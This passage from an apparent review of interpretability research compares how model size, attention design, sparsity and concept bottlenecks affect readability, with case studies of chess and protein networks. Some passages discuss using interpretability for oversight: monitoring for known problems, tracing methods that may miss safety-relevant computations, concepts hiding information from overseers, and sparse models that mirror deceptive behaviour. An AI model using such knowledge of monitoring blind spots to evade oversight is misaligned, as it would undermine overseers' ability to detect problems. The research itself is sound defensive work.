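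### Neurons that different models share

Much of this work covers a few models or a fairly small range of sizes. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) covered a much larger range in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, with language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted what they call Rosetta neurons, neurons that behave alike in models that different developers trained separately.

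To find shared neurons, they ran two language models of similar size on the same 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded how strongly every neuron responded to each token. They then correlated each neuron in one model with each neuron in the other, and counted a pair as shared if each neuron was the other's closest match. For vision models they did the same with 50,000 images. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

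In both kinds of model, the number of shared neurons followed a power law:

- shared neurons = *c* × *N*^α

Here *N* is the total number of neurons, *c* is a constant that depends on the models, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones (10^0.6), so their share of all neurons falls to about 40% of what it was. That figure would be 32% with α = 0.5 and 50% with α = 0.7. Untrained networks had hardly any matches at any size, so the growth in shared neurons isn't just a result of having more neurons to choose from.

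The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues measured how concentrated each neuron's effect on a language model's output is on a few tokens. This concentration rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed close to zero for the rest. For a family of vision models, they gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activate each neuron and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. The proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among the shared neurons and fell among the others.

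This difference can matter a lot to someone who relies on a neuron's label. Dravid and colleagues took two neurons from the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, one shared and one not, that both respond to the programming language JavaScript. They tested how well each neuron could pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shared neuron scored 0.98 and the other 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. The second neuron seems to respond to web programming more broadly, but a researcher who looked only at examples might have called both "JavaScript neurons". This was a single pair, which Dravid and colleagues chose as an illustration.

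They explain the power law with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank the features by how useful they are for reducing errors, and assume that the usefulness of the feature at rank *r* is proportional to *r*^−β, with β greater than 1. The network can "clean" a feature by reducing the interference from other features in its neuron, but the total amount of cleaning it can do is proportional to *N*. Cleaning a feature that is already clean brings little benefit, so the best plan is to clean the most useful features, down to some cutoff rank *r*₀, and leave the rest in superposition. Feature *r* then receives an amount of cleaning (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1, and the sum of these amounts is roughly proportional to *r*₀^β. Since the total is also proportional to *N*, *r*₀ is roughly proportional to *N*^(1/β).

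An α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. At that value, a network needs about 3.2 times as many neurons to double the number of features that have their own neuron. This is because moving the cutoff further down the list also makes every feature above it cleaner, which uses much of the added capacity. By the same reasoning, the shared neurons should become more selective while the rest do not.

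This theory assumes that a network has more features to represent than neurons, however large it gets. That is plausible for a language model, which learns from text on many subjects. It may be false for a network trained on a domain with few useful features, because a large enough network could in principle give each feature its own neuron. That would be an advantage of narrow training, and it would make a larger network easier to interpret than a smaller one with the same training. Dravid and colleagues did not test any such networks.

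### Attention design and size

The power law describes models in general, but two models of the same size can still differ a lot. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that attention-head design matters more than the number of parameters. In the standard design, each head has its own "keys", which determine where it finds information, and its own "values", which determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, which developers introduced to save memory, several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention.

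He gave the models three tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in a random sequence, and recalling simple facts such as the capital of France. For each task he switched off heads one at a time, in order of importance, until performance had fallen by 80%. A low number means the circuit is concentrated in a few heads. For facts, the table covers only the questions that all three models in a family could answer.

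| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated patterns | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | More than 20 (cannot do the task) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in one passage) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any trend within them. The largest Qwen model has about 44 times as many parameters as the smallest Pythia model, yet its circuits look far more concentrated. If this holds up, a developer who wants circuits that are easy to find might gain more from choosing the right attention design than from choosing a smaller model. Venkatesh points out that most leading models already use grouped-query attention or something similar.

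However, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, in their training methods and in how they divide text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges that only a comparison of otherwise identical models could isolate the effect of attention. He also asked the two families the factual questions in different formats.

The counts are also not directly comparable. Each layer of the largest Qwen model has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts seven heads. For repeated patterns, six removals could affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 that Pythia-6.9B needed. On the sentences about names, one removal from Qwen could affect seven heads, while no Pythia model needed more than five. When affected heads are counted, the grouped design has a clear advantage only on facts.

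A concentrated result also doesn't have to mean a simple circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head is in the first layer for both names and facts. Everything later in the model depends on that layer, so damage there could ruin many tasks even if the model carries out none of them in that layer. Venkatesh checked that removing a random head from the middle of the model did no harm, but this doesn't rule out that the head in the first layer does something very general.

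The results for the smallest Qwen model are inconsistent. In one passage Venkatesh writes that breaking its factual recall takes eight removals, but his table of results and another passage give one. This matters because he says that factual recall suddenly collapses into a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. If the right number is one, the count doesn't change between these sizes. Some evidence of a change remains, since switching off the whole first layer reduces accuracy by 36% in the smallest model and by more than 90% in the other two. He also makes a smaller error, giving the range for Pythia as 4 to 135 although two of his results for names are 2 and 3.

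The experiment establishes fairly well that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of this measure. It took 93 removals to stop Pythia-6.9B from recalling the facts that all three Pythia models can recall, but only 4 for the larger and harder set of facts that Pythia-6.9B can recall. So even for one model and one type of task, the choice of facts changed the count more than twentyfold. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits for the sentences about names grow with model size within the Pythia family, whereas Venkatesh's counts for the same task are 5, 2 and 3. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Tigges and colleagues measured how many parts are enough to do the task, and Venkatesh measured how many have to be removed to prevent it. But someone who read only one of these papers could get the wrong idea about whether small models have simpler circuits.

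### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

All of these circuits perform tasks that researchers chose because they are simple. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a language model arrives at its next word on any prompt (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers. This network has many more features than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time, so each is more likely to have a single meaning. The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features affect each other and the output on one prompt, and remove everything that has little influence.

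For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the original model and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method both to a small research model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. This allows a rough comparison between sizes:

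| | Small model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features in the largest replacement | 10 million | 30 million |
| Error in imitating the MLP layers | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |

The replacement for the larger model had three times as many features but still had nearly twice the error, and a researcher would have to interpret more than twice as many active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of a similar technique, found the same pattern across more model sizes. If the number of active features stays fixed, a larger language model needs a larger replacement to achieve the same error, and the returns from enlarging the replacement diminish faster. These results are the best evidence in this area that small models are easier to explain.

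However, the small model was far from transparent. Ameisen and colleagues ran its replacement by itself on prompts that the model gets right without being very confident, and the replacement agreed with the model on the most likely next token only half the time. The graphs also take the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so they show what information a head moved but not why.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method in case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that it gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases, their discoveries cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, because they chose the prompts themselves and judged what counted as satisfying. They give no such figure for the small model, so this work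 doesn't show whether the success rate falls with size. They also warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, and that finding nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Labelling the parts and accounting for the whole

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears when labelling a single component is distinguished from explaining the whole model. As models grow, it can become easier for a person to say correctly what a component responds to, even while as much or more of what the model does remains unexplained.

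The power law for shared neurons illustrates this. Suppose a model with 40,000 neurons shares 4,000 of them with other models. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons, about the most that Dravid and colleagues studied, would share roughly 42,000. The larger model has about ten times as many shared neurons, which tend to have a clear meaning, but the number of other neurons has grown from 36,000 to more than 1.9 million. The larger model is therefore a better place to look for a neuron that reliably detects JavaScript, but it is much harder to be sure that none of its neurons does anything unexpected.

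Cost grows in a similar way. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing 2 million neurons would cost about $7 million. Language models can now label neurons and check the labels far more cheaply, so price is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Cheaper labelling doesn't solve the problem that a neuron may behave differently on ordinary inputs than on the inputs that activate it most.

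Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and they warn that it may widen as models grow. This can happen even while researchers make steady progress in labelling components, as long as the models grow faster than the explained part. The gap also depends on how models are designed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that when developers build readable components into the design, measures of interpretability improve as they train with more computing power.

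Which of the two claims matters for oversight depends on the task. A monitoring tool that watches for one known problem needs only a few reliably labelled components, and a larger model may well supply better ones. Ruling out hidden problems requires an account of the whole model. A small model has the advantage there, but only in degree, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows.

### Size without narrowness

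These studies vary the size of models but rarely how narrow they are. Pythia, Qwen2.5, Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku were all trained on broad collections of text, and all can produce any text. Even if the smallest Pythia models have circuits with fewer parts, a specialised model fine-tuned from a large language model would still be large, so it would not share that benefit.

A proper test would compare networks that have the same design, number of parameters and amount of training, and differ only in the range of subjects in their data. The study by Zimmermann and colleagues includes a comparison that comes fairly close, between two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image model. One was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, each with one of a thousand labels, and the other on 400 million captioned images from the web, which cover a far wider range of subjects. People could interpret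 the units of the two versions about equally well.

Units in later layers were clearly easier to read than units in early layers in the version with broader training, but layer position made much less difference in the narrower version. A second pair of models with a different design showed the same pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a very large dataset may make later layers more readable and early ones less so. But the broader dataset was also 400 times larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity.

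## Models designed to be readable

A model's design seems to affect its readability more than the narrowness of its task does. Ordinary training rewards accurate outputs and does nothing to make a network's internals readable, whether the network does one task or thousands. Several groups have therefore changed a model's structure or training so that people can read at least part of it. Some of them compared their models with ordinary ones that had equally narrow training, and the ordinary ones were still hard to read.

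### Rules and scoring tables

The simplest design is a model short enough to read in full. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use such models for serious decisions, instead of using a second model to explain an opaque one. An explanation that matches the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even one that matches almost perfectly may rely on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

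Her alternative is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS produced it from data on Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
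- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the same data, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, but it needs only three items of information, while COMPAS needs more than 130. If people enter 1% of items incorrectly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms for the list.

The list is also easy to dispute. It predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, whatever his record, and a defence lawyer can object to that without knowing statistics. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. Yet COMPAS has a single task and a narrow output, and its documentation suggests that people could read it too if the company disclosed the formula. A narrow model can therefore be unreadable simply because its owner keeps it secret.

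CORELS finds its lists by minimising this quantity:

- share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

Here λ is how much accuracy the developer will give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule stays only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can exclude most of them mathematically, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. A related algorithm produces scoring tables. One table has five lines, each adding or subtracting a point for a factor such as age at release or earlier arrests. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of rearrest from 11.9% to 95.3%.

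Rudin's claim that such models lose little or no accuracy applies mainly to tables in which every column means something to a person. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more from using models it could interpret, because these helped it find errors in the data. In images, a pixel means nothing by itself, so a radiologist would learn nothing from a short rule about pixels. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she thinks developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy.

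Short rules therefore work only for narrow tasks, because a list like this can give only one kind of answer. But many narrow tasks lack suitable data. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine rather than the patient's condition.

### Networks with few connections

For tasks that do need a neural network, developers can restrict its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A zero weight means no connection, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. This discourages the network from spreading one feature across many neurons.

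The models learned from Python code. After each ordinary training update, the program kept the largest weights in each grid and set the others to zero. It kept all the weights at first and then gradually fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while the model still did the task well. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary, "dense" models with the same loss, which is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When they instead removed only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

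The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which selects the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An explanation like this can help an overseer, because it led to a failure that ordinary tests could easily have missed.

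Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The components of a circuit also do other things. Those in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. An inspector who didn't already know what to look for would probably not have found it.

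Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and have not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. When the researchers enlarged a network but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became both more capable and easier to interpret, so the models' readability did not come from their small size.

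### Testing one weight at a time

A model could have readable circuits for 20 chosen tasks and still be hard to understand everywhere else. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore samples single weights and examines when each one matters, across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

The researchers set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote about 100 short programs to describe those places, such as "a letter straight after a quotation mark". The researchers tested each description by switching the weight back on only where the description applied, and then only where it did not. For a good description, the first test should recover at least three-quarters of the weight's effect and the second at most a quarter. The description also had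 to apply to no more than half of the text, and its average score had to hold up reliably on ten new samples.

| Model | Training text | Most weights zero? | Nonzero weights that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model of Gao and colleagues | Python code | Yes | 15.0% |
| SimpleStories, sparse | Simple stories | Yes | 9.6% |
| SimpleStories, dense | Simple stories | No | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | Broad | No | 0.4% |

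The two SimpleStories models have the same architecture and the same narrow training text, so the difference between them should come from sparsity. The two dense models differ in the breadth of their training, among other things, and almost none of the weights in either one passed. In this comparison, narrow training without sparsity helped very little.

The strict test lowers pass rates considerably. For Pythia-70M, 12% of weights passed when their descriptions were tested on the same text the language model had used to write them. The paper's abstract reports 12 to 31% for sparse models, which is also higher than the strict results. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description, although about a quarter of the nonzero weights with the largest effects do. A description that passes explains when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

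### Few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* restricts the activity of neurons instead of their connections. The researchers trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token, which forces each neuron to specialise.

The test for this had a language model describe a neuron from text that strongly activates it, then use only that description to judge which of 20 new examples activate it. Across 100 neurons, the language model was right 86.6% of the time, against 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. Widening a dense model to the same number of neurons helped much less, so most of the gain comes from the restriction.

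The circuits are also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that. One of them represents hunger. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, they found circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

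They also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons, even though the two layers did the same computation on the same text and differed only in form. Narrow training did not prevent superposition here. Children's stories are about as narrow as ordinary language gets, but they evidently contain far more features than a dense layer of this size has neurons.

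To reach the same loss, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons in each layer as the dense one. That overhead looks much smaller than the overhead of setting weights to zero, but the result comes from a tiny model trained on children's stories, which is a poor basis for estimating the overhead at a useful size.

### Predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its prediction on concepts that people have named. A model for chest X-rays might first estimate "fluid in the lung" and "enlarged heart", then compute a diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor could check the estimates and correct any that are wrong. Researchers first developed this design for classification, where the task is narrow.

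Steerling-8B applies the idea to a general-purpose language model with about 8 billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Its developer, Guide Labs, explains the design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A language model attached about 500 million tags to passages of text, and the company merged these into 33,732 named concepts covering subjects and writing styles. A smaller model then labelled the training text with the concepts so that Steerling-8B could learn to detect them.

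Just before an ordinary language model chooses a token, it holds a list of numbers, *h*, and computes a score for every possible token as a weighted sum of those numbers. Steerling-8B first splits the list into three parts:

- *h* = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own learned list of numbers, which the model multiplies by how active the concept is. The model also learned 101,196 unnamed concepts without labels. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. A score of 10 for "olive" might consist of 6 from a concept for Mediterranean food, 3 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

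This split is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so the parts would add up to *h* even if the concepts were nonsense. The split is useful only if the remainder is small and the concepts are named correctly. Guide Labs removed the remainder from a smaller model, which forced every prediction through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from about 36% to 31%, and the company kept the remainder. Guessing gives 25% on this test.

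The concepts also explain only the last step. The 32 layers that compute *h* are an ordinary network, and the concept module accounts for about 4% of the parameters. A user can see that a concept contributed to a word but not why the concept was active. Guide Labs says that it does not claim people can understand the whole model.

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concepts are not the only possible reason for the gap. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged about 45%.

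Guide Labs also ran a better test, training pairs of smaller models with and without the concept module. It found that the module reduced performance slightly and that this effect did not grow with computing power. But the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which put them at a disadvantage. That disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which makes the trend look somewhat better than it is.

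### What the developer's metrics measure

Guide Labs bases its claim that interpretability improves with computing power on four metrics that it chose itself. All of them improved across its smaller models:

- how well the model detects the labelled concepts;
- how little the named and unnamed concepts overlap;
- how much of each score comes from concepts and not the remainder;
- how well the tokens that a concept promotes most fit its name.

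The first three metrics correspond to things that the training rewards. Their improvement shows that the training method still works at larger scale, which was not guaranteed, but it does not necessarily make the model easier for a person to understand. The third metric also counts named and unnamed concepts together, so Steerling-8B's score of 0.876 before instruction training could have come mostly from unnamed concepts.

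The fourth is better evidence because training does not reward it directly. A language model rated the match between names and tokens 3.77 out of 5 on average. But a name can fit the top tokens and still be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An overseer who used the concepts to look for discrimination would miss that information. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) makes the related point that concept-based models in general tie concepts to their meanings through training and not through the architecture.

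The metrics did not always improve together. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply late in the main training run. Further training reduced it, but the overlap nearly doubled when the company trained the model to follow instructions.

Changing a concept and watching the output is a more direct test, and the first version of the model did badly on it. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs pushed the model towards them. The company then trained the model to respond to these changes, and the average score for expressing the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Before that training, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 but produced much more fluent text.

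Outside tests have had mixed results. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports that suppressing groups of concepts reduced the probability of related words almost to zero, and that adding the concepts back raised it again. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested such methods on Steerling-8B and an ordinary Qwen model, and concluded that they could not correct a model's mistakes, even where the internal representations were nearly perfect. Changing what a model writes about may be easier than correcting its mistakes.

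### What a narrow task adds

Steerling-8B shows that a model with broad abilities can have a readable part. But the designs that let people read more have so far worked only on narrower problems. A person can read all of a rule list, a few complete circuits in a sparse model of Python code, and only the final step of Steerling-8B. This could be because researchers begin with easy cases, or because broad abilities are harder to make readable. Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. To find out whether breadth makes models harder to read, someone would need to train sparse models of the same design on narrow and broad data and compare their circuits, but the sparse models in these studies were all trained on narrow data.

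Readability is also more affordable for a narrow task, because a smaller model may be enough. If a dense model costs $1,000 to train, a sparse model of equal ability would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which a hospital group might pay for a model it uses every day. At the same rate, the sparse equivalent of a $100 million dense model would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also propose training a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception. In early experiments, changing single features in small sparse models moved the dense model's output in the direction they expected.

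Few developers of specialised models get these benefits at present, because fine-tuning an ordinary language model leaves it dense and without named concepts.

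## What has been learned from inside strong specialist networks

Few strong specialist networks have a readable design, so researchers have to study them after training. They have found real structure in chess, protein and genome networks, including concepts people recognise and a few that grandmasters could learn. But nobody has a full account of any of these networks. Experiments on medical imaging and Go networks have also revealed behaviour that surprised experts and that researchers still can't fully explain.

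### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search to find out whether it works out future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position. The network they studied has 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards, but its rating on the chess site Lichess is over 2600.

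The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They dropped the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela could not, which left about 22,500. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move that follows up the first. Leela processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a word, so the researchers could replace the activity for one square with activity from a slightly different position. When they did this for the square where the player's second move would land, in a middle layer, the effect was typically enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding two squares with an obvious role, the same replacement on the most sensitive other square would have reduced it only to about 37%.

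One attention head often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero, in this head. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads information from another network's activity. The probe identified where the second move would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

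Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about more than one line of play, though how it looks ahead varies a lot with the position.

The narrow task helped because each puzzle came with a known best continuation, so the researchers knew what to look for and could check whether they had found it. Even so, Jenner and colleagues say they don't understand the exact algorithm well. They also chose positions in which look-ahead was especially likely, so their results are weak evidence of how Leela chooses moves in ordinary positions.

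### Correct moves that the network discards

Even a correct account of the look-ahead would not always predict Leela's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activity after each layer to the network's output stage to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle layer, but the network ended up choosing a different move.

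They used selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

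The look-ahead was working in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests and got similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. The network seems to fail because its last layers favour safe moves. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

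Inspecting the network revealed a systematic weakness and a probable cause, and suggested a partial remedy, which is more than a list of failed puzzles would have provided. But an inspector who had found only the look-ahead mechanism could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the network would play a checkmate it had already found. These failures were observed in the network alone. The full Leela engine adds a search, so it may not fail in the same way during a game.

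### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal activity and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have, which required a method that did not start from a list of human ideas.

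They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it considered worse. Write *z*⁺ for the network's activity at a step of the preferred line and *z*⁻ for its activity at the same step of a worse one. A concept is a list of weights *v*, one for each number in the activity, that solves this problem:

- make the total size of the weights in *v* as small as possible;
- keep *v* · *z*⁺ at least as large as *v* · *z*⁻ at every step.

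The product *v* · *z* measures how strongly the concept is present. The first condition sets most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong in the line AlphaZero chose as in the alternative. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

To find concepts useful for teaching, Schut and colleagues kept only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not already know but could learn from examples. This test ruled out 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not seem specific to AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts.

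Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
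| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If it measures variation between concepts, the reported scores imply an error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain would probably not be due to chance. But there was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues accept that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

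Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and it isn't clear that anyone could have explained them. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. In their example, most players would use a rook to press an attack on the enemy king, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. Some of the world's best players could partly learn such concepts from examples, but they still disagreed with AlphaZero on about half the puzzles. A less skilled overseer would have little chance of telling a deep idea from a mistake.

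A chess network can become stronger without becoming less readable. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design that made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger. The features inside this network include well-known ideas, such as forks and pins, as well as less familiar patterns.

### Features in protein and genome models

To look inside biology models, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activity of one layer from a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. This separates many of the features that superposition mixes together in single neurons.

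In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied the method to an 8-million-parameter version of ESM-2. ESM-2 learns from protein sequences by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up proteins. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, which Simon and Zou expanded to more than 10,000 features. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which biologists record what parts of proteins do.

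In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a known concept, and the matches covered up to 143 concepts. At most 46 neurons in any layer matched a known concept, and they covered 15 concepts. The features reflect something the model learned, because when Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no features matched a biological concept, although hundreds still matched single types of amino acid.

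The standard for a match was fairly lenient. A feature needed a score above 0.5 on a scale that combines how often it is right when active with how many cases it finds, and it got full credit for finding a region if it responded to any part of it. But fewer than 20% of the features across the layers matched Swiss-Prot concepts. Some of the others may represent biology that nobody has recorded, and Simon and Zou used features to suggest missing entries in protein databases. Others may be meaningless, and comparing features with a database can't show which ones are.

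Language models can describe the remaining features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features from one layer of ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. The agents assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs and 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind. Simon and Zou counted matches to an independent database, whereas a language model can write a description of almost anything, so the rise from under 20% to 100% does not show that ESMC is easier to understand than ESM-2.

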